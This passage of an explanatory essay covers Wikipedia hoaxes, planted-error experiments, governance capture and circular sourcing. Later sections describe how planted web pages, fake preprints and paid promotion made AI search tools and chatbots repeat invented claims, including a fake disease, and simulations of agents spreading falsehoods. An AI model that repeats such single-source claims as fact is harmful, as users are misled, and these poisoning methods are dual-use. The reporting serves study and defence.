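Someone who plants errors on purpose can count the ones that nobody finds. Several people have tried this on Wikipedia, and their results seem to contradict one another.

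In 2004, Alexander Halavais, then at the University at Buffalo, added errors to 13 Wikipedia articles, ranging from obvious to subtle. They included the claims that the abolitionist Frederick Douglass had lived in Syracuse, New York, for four years and that the Disney film *The Rescuers Down Under* had won an Oscar for film editing, according to Route Fifty's *Wikipedia comes clean quick*. In a post that CommerceNet quotes, Halavais said he planned to leave the errors up for about two weeks and predicted that most would survive. Editors removed them all within three hours.

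Another test from the same period had the opposite result. In *Wikipedia != Authoritative?*, a post on the technology site Slashdot, Frozen North reported inserting five errors into Wikipedia over five days. All five lasted until Frozen North removed them.

*Early response to false claims in Wikipedia* (Magnus 2008) describes a more systematic test. Magnus, a philosopher, inserted small false claims into articles about famous and less famous philosophers in November and December 2007 and watched them for 48 hours. The raw data in Magnus's *Fibs in the Wikipedia* cover 36 of these claims. Editors removed 15 and flagged another 3 as doubtful or unsourced. The other 18 were still there, unflagged, after 48 hours. Anderson's *48 Hours on Wikipedia* gives a median response time of 2 hours and 15 minutes, and about twice that for the less prominent articles.

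*Early response to false claims in Wikipedia, 15 years later* (Magnus, 2023) repeated the experiment and found "surprisingly similar results", although Wikipedia and its community had changed.

Gregory Kohs planted misinformation in 30 Wikipedia articles and left it there. According to the account that Durusau (2015) quotes in *Most misinformation inserted into Wikipedia may persist*, 63% of the errors lasted for weeks or months. One described students in three-piece suits leading hikes in the Galápagos Islands, and another blamed the pain of inflammation on the body's release of rhyolite, a volcanic rock. These two and a third, about an early machine for making paper bags, were viewed more than 125,000 times in a little over six weeks. When Kohs tried to clean up, an administrator blocked his user account after eight repairs. Another editor then put falsehoods back, on the theory that editors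 should undo whatever a blocked user has done.

Much of the disagreement comes from how easily editors could connect one error to the next. Crawford (2004), in *Wikipedia and Worth*, relays three of Wikipedia's defences from a member of its technical team: volunteers watch a list of recent changes, contributors are notified of edits to articles they follow, and anyone who catches a bad edit can look up other edits from the same internet address. If Halavais made all 13 changes from one address, finding one could have exposed the rest, which would make them closer to one test than to 13 independent tests.

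Magnus tried to leave less of a trail, but editors still found one. One editor removed the false claims about Carl Hempel, Montaigne and Thomas Aquinas within 44 minutes, in the order Magnus had entered them. Another did the same with three more. Three editors made 10 of the 15 removals. They were reacting at least partly to a suspicious contributor, and an isolated error by someone with a good record would have been harder to find this way.

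Editors also removed claims for reasons unrelated to their truth. One editor deleted a false nickname for Martin Heidegger, calling it a trivial detail that had received too much weight. A false claim about David Hume's wrestling went unflagged for about 52 hours, until an editor came to the page to undo obscene vandalism.

How hard a claim was to check also mattered. Disproving that Kant's poems circulated among his friends is much harder than looking up a list of Oscar winners, and the Kant claim survived the two days. So did the claim that Descartes was briefly a Freemason. Both men's articles are famous, but few readers know their lives in such detail. This does not explain every failure. A dictionary would have exposed the rhyolite error in seconds, but apparently nobody corrected it in tens of thousands of views.

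The length of the tests accounts for some of the remaining difference. In Magnus's first experiment, editors removed or flagged 18 fibs, 16 of them within nine hours. Most of the fibs that got through the first evening were still there when the test ended. Kohs waited for weeks and found a similar share still in place. Known hoax articles follow the same pattern, with many detected early and few afterwards.

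Initial review does seem to catch hoaxes more reliably in new articles than in new sentences, at least if few hoaxes remain undiscovered. New articles go through patrol, while a changed sentence is one of a huge number of edits (almost a million in June 2004, by Crawford's account). But a prank by two students in St Louis shows that a false article can sometimes survive where a false sentence does not. Business Insider's *Wikipedia's longest hoax ever gets busted after more than 10 years* reports that they and their friends tried for at least two years to add a line to a professional football player's page, and editors deleted it every time. The hoax article they eventually created lasted over a decade. People were probably watching the footballer's page, but nobody had a reason to follow a subject that did not exist.

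Crawford quotes a technical team member who expected editors to notice even obscure errors within weeks or months, and who thought obscure errors would do less harm. Crawford objected that obscure errors are worse in one respect, because readers cannot easily check them against another source. Mustelodon and Isaacson support Crawford's view.

### Does public attention attract hoaxes?

Hoaxers may also choose subjects because people are already interested in them. Elebiary and Ciampaglia tested this with the traffic to the genuine pages that each hoax linked to, which they used as a rough measure of interest in its subject. They had traffic records for 83 of their 190 hoaxes. For each one they took the typical daily traffic in the week before its creation and in the week after, and calculated

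(before − after) ÷ (before + after).

A positive result means interest came mostly before the article. They then subtracted the average result for all genuine articles created the same day. This step matters because earlier research had found that new articles in general tend to follow a burst of interest.

The difference was positive for 75 of the 83 hoaxes, with an average of 0.123. On a day when ordinary articles showed no change, this would mean a fall from 640 daily views before the hoax to 500 after it. Elebiary and Ciampaglia give a 95% confidence interval of 0.1227 to 0.1234, which is implausibly narrow for so few hoaxes with such varied results. It probably reflects the 10,000 random resamples they drew rather than the uncertainty from so small a sample. The count of 75 out of 83 is better evidence that the effect is real.

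The result shows that interest tends to come before hoaxes, but not that it causes them. A news story could bring readers to a subject and separately give somebody an idea for a prank. Links are also a rough guide to an article's subject, since an article may link to a country or a year that has little to do with its topic. The public list contains hoaxes that lasted more than a month after patrol or that reliable media discussed, so it may overrepresent hoaxes close to popular subjects.

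If the effect is real, hoaxes also appear in Wikipedia's coverage of popular subjects, not just in neglected articles. A hoaxer can invent a minor figure in an event that many people are reading about, and even readers who know the event well may not be able to tell that the person never existed.

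## What happens when one contributor seems to know more than everyone else?

Volunteers who cannot judge a claim often judge the person who made it instead. This saves time as long as somebody has checked that person's earlier work. On a niche topic, perhaps nobody has, and an editor's reputation may rest on how much they have written and how confidently. If that editor is the main source of errors, the other volunteers are deferring to the person whose work most needs checking.

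The account that wrote the Bicholim conflict article stopped editing after the article's nomination for featured status failed, so other editors had little time to build trust in it. Zhemao, a user of the Chinese Wikipedia, kept editing for years.

### The Zhemao articles

Zhemao became the Chinese Wikipedia's apparent authority on medieval Russia. She created 206 articles and contributed to hundreds more, writing several million words, according to Sixth Tone's *She Spent a Decade Writing Fake Russian History. Wikipedia Just Noticed*. Many of the articles centered on a great silver mine that never existed. She placed it at Kashin, a real town in what was then the principality of Tver, and wrote that 30,000 slaves and 10,000 freedmen worked there. She also described a series of wars between 1305 and 1485 in which the dukes of Moscow, who really were rivals of Tver, fought Tver for the mine.

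The article also described the soil, the layout of the mine and the refining process. It said that peasants discovered the silver in 1344, according to Slashdot's *A Bored Chinese Housewife Spent Years Falsifying Russian History On Wikipedia*, which reproduces long extracts from a report by Vice. If both summaries are accurate, the article placed Moscow's war over the mine 39 years before the discovery.

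Most successful hoaxes lack the web of connected articles that surrounds a real subject, but Zhemao built one herself with 206 articles that linked to one another. John Yip, a veteran editor of the Chinese Wikipedia, told Vice that the entries formed "a system that can exist on its own".

Zhemao's user profile gave other editors a reason to trust her. She claimed to be a diplomat's daughter with a doctorate in world history from Moscow State University and a Russian husband. She was actually a housewife with a high-school education who could read neither Russian nor English. She also ran at least four accounts that vouched for one another. One posed as a doctoral student at Peking University who specialised in Russian history and knew Zhemao personally, and Zhemao held a public conversation with another. Editors who read these exchanges would have seen what appeared to be several specialists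 agreeing. In early 2022 Yip gave Zhemao a barnstar, an informal award Wikipedia editors use to thank one another.

Zhemao's references were harder to recognize as false than the invented books in the Bicholim article. In 2013, the Signpost had distinguished three ways of inserting a falsehood: without a reference, with a real reference that does not support it, or with a reference to a work that does not exist. Zhemao used both real and invented works. She cited a nonexistent Chinese translation of Sergey Solovyov's real 29-volume history of Russia. She also cited an academic paper on automated mining in the twenty-first century as a source for medieval mining methods. This is a failed verification, meaning that the source exists but does not support the claim. A catalogue search was enough to expose the Bicholim books, but it would have found the mining paper and made her article look more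 credible.

Chinese Wikipedia's volunteers normally checked new articles for obvious plagiarism and for the presence of sources. Zhemao's articles passed both checks. Her article on the Soviet deportations of Chinese people, a real subject, received featured status, and versions of it appeared on the English, Arabic and Russian Wikipedias. A reader who compared the four would have found that they agreed, because they all came from the same text.

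Reports differ on when Zhemao began. According to Sixth Tone, she worked for more than ten years, starting in 2010 with false stories about Heshen, a notoriously corrupt official of China's Qing dynasty. Vice dates all 206 articles to 2019 or later. IFLScience quotes Wikipedia's investigation, which attributes the 2010 falsifications of Qing history to an account called "The studious rookie". At least one of the accounts had edits going back to 2010 but came under her control only in 2019, which may explain some of the confusion.

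### How a novelist found out

Yifan, a Chinese fantasy novelist, came across the silver mine while looking for ideas in history. He read on through the wars and the biographies. When he looked for more detail, he found that the Russian Wikipedia's articles on the same subjects were much shorter or did not exist. This was odd, since Russian editors should know more about medieval Tver than Chinese ones. He also checked the footnote on medieval mining and found that it cited the paper on modern automation.

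Neither step required any knowledge of Russian history. Yifan needed more help to confirm his suspicion, so he asked Russian speakers, who could not find the battles in Russian historical records. Some of Zhemao's citations were to pages or editions that did not exist. In June 2022 Yifan published his conclusions on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site.

Comparing language editions can expose a false claim only while it appears in a single edition. Comparison would have done little against Mustelodon, an invented mammal that had spread to five editions, and it could have made Zhemao's article on the deportations look more reliable. Yifan had the advantage of checking the article on the mine before anyone had translated it.

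Chinese Wikipedia's editors blocked Zhemao's accounts and reviewed nearly 300 articles she had worked on. The articles mixed real princes with imaginary ones, and some volunteers asked experts for help in telling them apart. By 17 June the editors had deleted most of the fictitious articles and undone her changes to existing ones. They kept a few entries that other contributors had improved. The review was still under way in July, and an official notice warned that false information might have reached other platforms.

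In an apology, Zhemao said she began by piecing together scholarly texts with a translation tool and filling the gaps from her imagination. She then wrote later articles to cover for earlier ones, and could not bring herself to delete hundreds of thousands of words. She said she created the other accounts as imaginary friends because she was lonely. If her account is true, the hoax began as bad translation and became deliberate only when she had to defend it.

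In covering the exposure, Sixth Tone at first told its readers that the town of Kashin was fictional too. It corrected the mistake after reading a report on the Russian-language news site Meduza through Google Translate.

### Editions written by people who do not know the language

Incompetence can go uncorrected for as long as deception if nobody else working on a Wikipedia edition knows its language well. In August 2020 a Reddit user called Ultach complained that one person had written much of the Scots Wikipedia without being able to speak Scots, a close relative of English. The contributor was an American teenager who had started at 12 and had since become an administrator, a trusted user who can delete pages and block accounts.

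Neatorama's *The Scots Wikipedia was Mainly Written by a Teenager Who Doesn't Speak* (2020) relays an estimate that one teenager wrote around 20,000 Scots Wikipedia articles, a third of the total. *The hijacking of the Scots language* (Wordsworth, 2020) gives a range of a fifth to a half of 60,000 entries, or 12,000 to 30,000. Verdict reported that the teenager made over 100,000 edits between 2013 and 2020, nearly 40 a day, apparently in good faith. The teenager replaced English words with Scots ones, not always correctly, and left the English grammar as it was.

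Wordsworth quotes an entry calling the Roman Catholic Kirk "the lairgest Christian denomination in aw the warld". The statement is true, so a reviewer who compared it with a source would have found nothing wrong. The spelling would also have looked convincing to someone who did not speak Scots.

Some people had noticed that the language was strange. In 2014, according to Wikipedia's article *Scots Wikipedia*, Jane C. Hu of the online magazine Slate compared the edition's prose to a transcript of someone speaking English with a Scottish accent. A Wikipedia editor had even proposed closing the edition, believing it was a practical joke. But people who look down on Scots say similar things about the language itself, so its defenders had reason to discount these remarks. Chris Robinson, director of the Dictionary of the Scots Language, had welcomed the edition's success as an answer to those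 who "decry Scots".

About 1.5 million people said in Scotland's 2011 census that they could speak Scots, so many people could have recognised the problem. Probably few of them edited Scots Wikipedia. Most Scots speakers also read English and could find a longer article on almost any subject in the English edition.

The Greenlandic Wikipedia lacked even an apparent expert. It had grown to some 1,500 articles in a language with around 57,000 speakers. People who did not speak Greenlandic had published virtually all of them, according to Kenneth Wehr, who managed the edition and now teaches the language in Denmark. He suspects that hardly any Greenlanders ever contributed. Many articles were machine translations that the people who posted them could not have read. The Scots contributor had needed seven years of daily work, but anyone with a translation program can fill a page in an unfamiliar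 language within a minute.

Wehr deleted most of the articles and eventually asked Wikimedia to close the Greenlandic edition, which it did in 2025. The closure left Greenlandic speakers without an encyclopedia to improve, but it was one of the few remedies that did not require finding fluent reviewers.

### Croatian Wikipedia

Editors on Croatian Wikipedia recognised false claims and objected to them for years, but the claims stayed because a small group of administrators controlled the means of correcting them. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (Kharazian, Starbird and Hill, 2023) calls this governance capture, by analogy with a private interest taking over the institutions of a state. The Record's *Wikimedia bans admin of Wikipedia Croatia for pushing radical right agendas* quotes a report from the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, which dates the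 group's control from 2011 to 2020. Its members were apparently "real-life friends, ideological sympathisers, and political allies".

The group favoured the Ustaše, the fascist movement that governed Croatia as a Nazi puppet state during the Second World War. The Ustaše ran Jasenovac, one of the largest concentration camps in Europe. Between 2017 and 2020 the Croatian article called it a "collection and labor camp" and gave known deniers' much lower victim estimates the same weight as those of historians. Jasenovac is a well-known subject. The English, German, French and Spanish editions all described it accurately, and in 2018 the news site Balkan Insight cited several Croatian historians who considered the Croatian edition unreliable.

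Croatian editors who tried to correct such articles risked losing their accounts. Kharazian and colleagues interviewed one who remembered an administrator blocking somebody for pointing out the edition's far-right bias, calling it hate speech. Another said administrators repeatedly deleted additions on LGBT subjects over technical points of language or style. The group also used false accounts to rig elections for administrators. Wikipedia guards against this with a role called checkuser, whose holders can see the internet addresses behind accounts. A third interviewee said one of the leaders had given the role to two friends, one of whom later fabricated the data.

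Croatian Wikipedia was not especially short of editors. Kharazian and colleagues give figures for the four Wikipedias in closely related forms of the same language, including average monthly editors and readers since 2016.

| Edition | Articles | Active editors a month | Articles per active editor | Devices used to read it each month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serbian | 662,000 | 318 | about 2,100 | 4 million |
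| Croatian | 213,000 | 181 | about 1,200 | 4 million |
| Bosnian | 90,000 | 44 | about 2,000 | 1 million |
| Serbo-Croatian | 457,000 | 40 | about 11,400 | 2 million |

The Croatian edition had the fewest articles per editor, yet it was the only one of the four that a single group took over completely. The averages include the group's own members and some months after it lost control, and they do not show how many editors felt free to object. Still, a shortage of editors cannot fully explain the takeover. The Bosnian and Serbo-Croatian editions were probably less attractive targets because they had fewer readers, and the Serbo-Croatian one also had little connection with any national cause.

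Serbian Wikipedia is the more useful comparison, since it had as many readers as Croatian Wikipedia and was just as tempting to nationalists. One of its founders said that in the early days anyone could become an administrator after editing for a month, and a bureaucrat, who appoints and removes administrators, after two. On Croatian Wikipedia, one man was for a time practically the only active bureaucrat. Serbian editors also wrote rules for removing administrators and required voters to have had an active account for at least three months. One Serbian editor estimated that liberals and right-wingers were split about 50–50, so neither side could easily silence the other.

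This explanation rests on 15 interviews held in 2022, after the capture had ended. Five were with editors of the Croatian edition and four with editors of the Serbian edition. The two editions differed in several ways, and two cases cannot show which difference mattered most. An edition can also avoid capture and still be inaccurate. An early version of the Serbian article on the 1995 Srebrenica massacre played down the killings.

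Complaints about the Croatian administrators had begun by about 2007, according to *Croatian Wikipedia* (Smallbones, 2021). In November 2020, after a public discussion, volunteers from across Wikipedia's editions banned the group's leader, Kubura, from all of them. The Foundation's report appeared seven months later, although The Record credits the ban to the Foundation and its investigation. The report recommended that the Croatian, Serbian and Bosnian communities choose administrators jointly and consider merging their editions again, and warned that the banned administrators might return under new names. Jan Eissfeldt, the Foundation's head of trust and safety, admitted that the Foundation had not adequately understood the risks of splitting one language community into several Wikipedias.

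More people who could read Russian might have exposed Zhemao sooner, and a few fluent editors could have stopped the Scots articles. Croatian Wikipedia had capable reviewers, but its administrators drove many of them away. Recruiting reviewers does not help much if the people they review can force them out. Kharazian and colleagues found similar complaints about the Azerbaijani, Japanese, Chechen and Hindi editions.

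### How the errors reach AI translation

Mistakes in a small Wikipedia edition can also spread through AI systems that learn from it. Suppose somebody machine-translates an English article into a language with few speakers and publishes the result on that language's Wikipedia. Developers later collect text in the language to train a new program, and they include the article as an example of how people write. If the new program picks up the mistakes, the next contributor who relies on it will publish more of them. An article written badly by a person, like those on the Scots Wikipedia, can start the same process.

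One bad Wikipedia article matters little in English, because developers have so much other text to train programs on. In a small language, Wikipedia may be one of the largest collections of writing online. If it supplied half of a program's training text, and half of that were uncorrected machine translation, a quarter of the training text would be the output of earlier programs.

Volunteers working on four African-language editions of Wikipedia estimated that 40% to 60% of the articles in those editions were uncorrected machine translations, according to *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral*, an MIT Technology Review investigation. The magazine also audited the edition in Inuktitut, an Indigenous language of Canada related to Greenlandic, and estimated that more than two thirds of the pages longer than a few sentences contained some machine translation.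 The volunteers know their editions well, but their estimates are informal, and a polished machine translation can pass for human writing.

None of these numbers measures how much worse a translation program becomes when it is trained on the suspect articles. To find out, researchers would have to train the same program twice, with and without those articles, and ask fluent speakers to compare the results. They would also need to replace the removed articles with an equal amount of good text, since training on less text may itself make a program worse. Good text and fluent speakers are both hard to find in the languages where the problem is probably most serious.

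## How does a false claim gain sources after it is published?

A false claim on Wikipedia may start with no source at all and acquire several later. Circular sourcing is the process by which people copy a claim from one place into others and then cite the copies as evidence for it. The online magazine Input describes the usual sequence:

1. Somebody adds a false statement to Wikipedia without a source.
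2. A journalist repeats the statement in an article.
3. A Wikipedia editor finds the article and cites it as the source for the original statement.

Only the first person has to be dishonest, and nobody does if the statement began as a mistake. The sourced claim can also pass the checks that exposed earlier fabrications. ShelfSkewed found no trace of a book that the Bicholim article cited, and Yifan saw that a paper on modern automation could not support a claim about medieval mining. But a reader who looks up the journalist's article will find that it exists and supports the statement.

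### Why a second source may add nothing

People often test a doubtful claim by looking for a second source, but this helps only if the second author found out independently. Suppose a reader thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and that a careful author is nine times as likely to publish it if it is true as if it is false. Publication by one such author should raise the reader's estimate that the claim is true to 90%, and publication by five who worked separately should raise it above 99.9%. If four of the five copied the first, the estimate should stay at 90%. If the first had copied an anonymous Wikipedia edit without checking it, all five together are no stronger evidence than the edit.

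In *Wikipedia everywhere?* (2025), Zeitlyn, an anthropologist at Oxford, describes trying to find out how many administrative units Cameroon had in 1955 and in later years. Over two years, he kept finding copies of the same Wikipedia pages, mostly unacknowledged. A researcher could think there were five consistent sources when there was only one, and Zeitlyn considered the main Wikipedia entries misleading at best. Counting official sources would not have settled everything either, because two Cameroonian bodies named different towns as the centre of one department. Zeitlyn relied on the original presidential decree to choose between them.

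According to Input, it is practically impossible to know how common circular sourcing is because it is so hard to detect. Most known cases came to light through a confession or a lucky observation.

### Jar'Edo Wens

On 29 May 2005, someone using an Australian internet address added a god called Jar'Edo Wens to Wikipedia's coverage of Aboriginal mythology, according to The Journal's *Wikipedia's longest-lived hoax has finally been outed*. Someone at the same address soon created a separate article describing him as a god of "earthly knowledge and physical might". People could still create articles without an account, and Wikipedia did not yet have a patrol for new ones. The name is probably a disguised "Jared Owens". The prankster also added a being called Yohrmum, or "your mum".

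Few editors visited the page over the next decade, according to a Washington Post report on the South African news site IOL. Together the two accounts give this chronology:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 2005 | An anonymous user adds Jar'Edo Wens and Yohrmum |
| 2006 | Somebody corrects the grammar of the Jar'Edo Wens article |
| About 2007 | An editor deletes Yohrmum as "suspected old vandalism" and leaves Jar'Edo Wens |
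| 2009 | An editor tags the article for problems that include a lack of sources |
| November 2014 | An anonymous user tags it as a possible hoax, having failed to find the god in several works on Aboriginal religion |
| 1 March 2015 | Several editors begin to discuss whether it is a hoax |
| 3 March 2015 | An administrator, Ira Matetsky, deletes it |

The best early chance to catch the hoax came when someone deleted Yohrmum. Wikipedia's page history would have shown that the same address had added both names, and editors used such records to remove several of Magnus's planted errors within minutes. Whoever deleted Yohrmum either did not check the history or did not find the other name suspicious.

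The 2009 tag identified a real problem, but no editor had to fix it. Meanwhile, a printed book, Matthew McCormick's *Atheism and the Case Against Christ*, included the god in a chapter on gods that had fallen out of favour. An editor trying to resolve the tag could then have cited the book in good faith, and the next editor would have had less reason to doubt the article. Mustelodon, the invented fossil mammal, also appeared in a book, in 2019.

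The anonymous user of 2014 avoided this problem by consulting works on Aboriginal religion instead of searching for the name. The article still stayed up for more than three months afterward. Another editor observed that the name did not fit Australian naming conventions. Noticing this takes some knowledge of the languages, unlike noticing that "Yohrmum" sounds like "your mum".

Matetsky told the Washington Post that Wikipedia should be compared with whatever else appears at the top of a Google search. The newspaper pointed out that this is impossible when there are no other results. Nobody outside Wikipedia had any reason to write about Jar'Edo Wens until they had read about him there.

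### Alan MacMasters

The toaster is a familiar object, but its invention is a niche topic. In February 2012, a university lecturer warned a class against relying on Wikipedia and mentioned a friend who had named himself there as the toaster's inventor. A student called Alex replaced that name with the name of his own friend Alan MacMasters, who was sitting next to him, and wrote that MacMasters had invented the toaster in Edinburgh in 1893. BBC's *Alan MacMasters* tells the story from interviews with both men.

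The Daily Mirror soon included MacMasters's toaster among Britain's life-changing inventions. A year after the first edit, Alex created a biography of the inventor, illustrated with a photograph of himself altered to look Victorian. He kept adding details, such as a role in lighting the London Underground. When the press repeated them, he cited the press reports in the Wikipedia article himself, whereas in most circular sourcing the person who adds the citation acts in good faith.

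More than a dozen books in various languages named MacMasters as the inventor of the toaster. The Scottish government's Brand Scotland website listed the toaster as an example of the nation's inventiveness, and a museum in the United States retold his story. A Scottish primary school held a day of activities in his memory, and a chef created a dessert in his honour on a BBC cookery programme. In 2018 the Bank of England put him on a list of 989 apparently eligible candidates for the £50 note, but dropped him after further checks.

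A 15-year-old schoolboy called Adam exposed the hoax in July 2022. A teacher had mentioned the Wikipedia article in class, and Adam, who was studying photography, thought the portrait looked edited. He said so on a Reddit forum about Wikipedia vandalism. Several people replied that they had used the picture in school presentations. Members of Wikipediocracy, a site that criticises Wikipedia, shared the discussion, and editors nominated the article for deletion within 24 hours.

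Adam did not suspect that the inventor was imaginary. He succeeded because he examined the one piece of evidence he could judge for himself. Comparing the books with the newspapers would not have helped, but historical evidence could also have exposed the hoax. The BBC's reporter learned from toaster collectors and museum curators that Frank Shailor had applied for the first patent on a commercially successful toaster in 1909, on behalf of General Electric.

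### Amelia Bedelia

Amelia Bedelia is the literal-minded housekeeper in a series of American children's books. In January 2009, as a prank, EJ Dickson and a fellow student wrote on Wikipedia that the series' first author, Peggy Parish, had based Amelia on a maid in Cameroon. They gave no source, and the prank lasted until Dickson confessed to it. The Signpost quotes the passage, which also mentions Parish's experiences "in North Africa", although Cameroon is in Central Africa.

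Journalists began sharing the passage on Twitter in July 2014. In The Daily Dot's *How I accidentally started a Wikipedia hoax about Amelia Bedelia* (2014), Dickson lists some of the places that had repeated it, including a Taiwanese professor's lesson plan, a book about Jews and Jesus, and numerous blogs. One blogger had used the claim to suggest that Amelia's mistakes reflected misunderstandings between a Cameroonian maid and an American family.

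Herman Parish, who took over the Amelia Bedelia series from his aunt, apparently told a local newspaper in 2009 that she had based the character on "a French colonial maid in Cameroon". He may have read this on Wikipedia, or the reporter may have read it there and asked him about it. Either way, an editor checking the claim would have had strong reason to trust the author's nephew and successor.

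Dickson also noticed that the people who repeated the claim avoided naming Wikipedia. They referred instead to "the literature I've read" or to Parish. Schools teach students not to cite Wikipedia, which gives writers who do use it a reason to hide it. Their readers then can't tell that several apparent sources have the same origin.

Dates can reveal the connection, because Wikipedia's page history shows when a claim first appeared and an editor can then look for an older source. No account of the Cameroonian maid could have predated January 2009, and none of MacMasters's toaster could have predated February 2012. A claim with no older source may still be true, but the newer sources need an explanation. Editors have to be suspicious before they make this check, and the Amelia Bedelia claim gave them little reason to be. Milowent, a Wikipedia editor who studies hoaxes, told Dickson that people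 would have caught a more sensational invention at once.

### When one web page is all the evidence

AI systems that search the web can repeat a false claim without waiting for a journalist or an editor. They retrieve pages that match the user's question, rank and filter them, and use a language model to write an answer from the pages that remain. On a subject with thousands of pages, a false page has to compete with the others at each stage, but if only one page mentions the subject, that page may supply the whole answer. The user sees the answer first and may never open the source.

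Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, showed how a false claim can spread in February 2026. He published a page on his own website that ranked technology journalists by how well they eat hot dogs, and put himself first, citing a South Dakota contest that never took place. Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking within 24 hours, he says in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. According to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*, both Google's Gemini app and its AI Overviews, the summaries above ordinary search results, copied the text from his page almost word for word. Anthropic's chatbot Claude did not repeat the claim.

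The answers changed after Germain revealed what he had done. Gizmodo found that Google's overview now stated that no prominent technology journalists were known to eat hot dogs competitively. ChatGPT first gave a hypothetical ranking of other journalists and, when questioned further, traced the claim to a single misleading or humorous source. Another chatbot, Grok, was also calling the page fake by 25 February, judging by an answer that a reader posted below Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026).

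Germain had also invented a ranking of traffic police by their skill with hula hoops. When his Scientific American interviewer searched for it during their conversation, Google's overview presented the imaginary officers as real, even though publicity had already exposed another of his false pages.

The same weakness affects questions with higher stakes. Gizmodo relays two of Germain's examples. AI answers falsely said that a brand of cannabis gummies had no side effects, and AI recommendations of hair-transplant clinics came directly from press releases.

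### Bixonimania

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eye disease to show students how information gets into language models. She called it bixonimania and blamed it on screen use. *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* dates the start of the experiment to early 2024. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she says she mentioned the disease in blogs and described it in preprints, which are papers that researchers post before peer review.

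She filled the preprints with warnings. The lead author's name means roughly "the Lying Loser", and he worked at a nonexistent university in a nonexistent city. The methods section said the whole paper was made up, and the acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise. Anyone who read the preprints would have known they were a joke.

ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot described bixonimania, an invented disease, as real, according to OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026). Chatbots also elaborated on it and advised people to see an ophthalmologist. When Osmanovic Thunström described only the symptoms, they first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania after she had ruled out the common, better-documented explanations and mentioned screens.

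The disease then gained a better source when a paper in a peer-reviewed journal cited one of the preprints and described bixonimania as an emerging condition. Osmanovic Thunström believes this made chatbots more likely to treat the disease as real, although she did not test them with and without the new paper. The people who wrote and reviewed the paper had evidently not read the preprint, or at least not its methods section.

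A chatbot may have found the disease through a web search or learned about it in training. Deleting a page can remove it from future search results, but a model that has already trained on the page may repeat the claim until its developers retrain or otherwise change the model.

### How many pages does it take?

Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, ran controlled tests on ten AI search services used in China and the West. They published posts about an invented concept that had never appeared on the web, with distinctive names, phrases and figures they could later recognise in the services' answers. Eight services cited the posts within seven days, the fastest after 24 hours. In the strongest case, 65.7% of the later answers contained one of the planted details.

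Publishing more pages did not reliably have more effect. In some tests a single article was enough, while a self-hosted website with 40 posts went uncited for a week. Germain's page was also on his own site but worked within a day, perhaps because search engines already gave some weight to a working journalist's site. The researchers also paid a marketing service $14 to publicise an invented research topic, and one AI service cited the result within an hour. They made only one such purchase, so it is unclear how often this works.

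*False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how paid services filled the web with promotional articles about a smart wristband that does not exist, and several AI assistants recommended it as a top choice.

Yu and colleagues simulated circular sourcing using only AI agents. Each agent had a private memory, could message the others and could search a shared set of web pages. Some agents had instructions to promote one of 540 false claims, and the others had to judge it. Any agent that accepted the claim published an article supporting it, which the rest could find in the next round.

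Acceptance reached as high as 96.0% among the agents that had to judge the claims. It barely fell when the promoters stopped, because their articles and the other agents' memories remained. Acceptance stayed high even when the agents that had accepted a claim never published anything. These agents could consult only the simulated web and one another, so the percentages do not predict how often AI systems accept false claims on the real web.

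AI can also write the page where a false claim first appears. Halupedia is a playful website that generates fictitious encyclopedia articles on request. The OECD's *AI-Powered Halupedia Generates Fabricated Encyclopedia Entries, Raising Misinformation Risks* classifies it as a hazard because other people might take the articles for fact, but records no harm.

### Do well-covered topics resist?

Germain expects AI systems to answer questions about Plato's main ideas well, because so many sources agree on them. This is plausible, but the experiments by Liu and colleagues provide little evidence about it, because they used invented topics and topics with little competition. Liu and colleagues do not claim that anyone could change an arbitrary answer this way.

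One failed prank offers some evidence that existing coverage makes an AI system's answer harder to change. Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, published a page that ranked her above Germain at hot-dog eating, but the AI system still named him as champion. Germain attributes this to the several pages that already mentioned his title, including his own BBC article saying it was false. If he is right, existing coverage can protect a false answer as well as a true one.

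*The Synthetic Web* (2026) tested six leading AI models in an artificial version of the web, with one plausible false article placed at the top of the search results. The models' accuracy collapsed, even though they had unrestricted access to pages with the truth. They made few extra searches, and their confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right.

In that experiment, the false article was ranked first in the search results from the start. On the real web, a false page about Plato would have to outrank thousands of others to reach that position, while a page about an invented disease or contest would have no competition. Wide coverage of a subject may therefore protect a model's answers mainly by keeping false pages out of the top results, and much less once the model has read one.

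### What the companies changed

Google now defines spam to include attempts to manipulate "generative AI responses" in its search engine. The earlier wording, which Search Engine Land quotes, covered only attempts to deceive users or make pages rank highly. The wording changed on 15 May 2026, according to PPC Land (2026). Google told reporters that it had only clarified rules it already enforced (Ticong, 2026, *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages*). Sites that break the policy may rank lower or not appear in the results.

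Google's results show signs of improvement. *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds* (Rijo, 2026) covers the work of Ray, the search specialist who had tipped off Germain. She found that AI Overviews' citations of lists in which a company ranks itself first had fallen by 38%. Of the AI answers that did cite such a list, 83% left out the company that had written it. But these lists usually concern products with competitors, so the system has other pages to use. The spam policy also targets deliberate manipulation, so it would not stop somebody from innocently copying a false claim out of a book, which is how much circular sourcing works.

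AI companies could also check the sites they rely on most more closely. For the ten services that Liu and colleagues tested, the 20 most-cited sites supplied between 20.5% and 70.8% of citations, so a company could review a large share of its sources by checking a small number of sites. It could then tell users when an answer depends on a single page, as ChatGPT eventually did with the hot dogs.

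In Yu and colleagues' simulation, refutations of the particular claim and corrections from the platform worked better than general precautions. At best, acceptance fell from 84.4% to 27.8%, and no measure eliminated the false beliefs. Refuting a particular claim also requires someone who already knows it is false. Germain and Osmanovic Thunström could refute the claims in their cases because they had invented them.

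## When is the absence of objections evidence that a claim is true?

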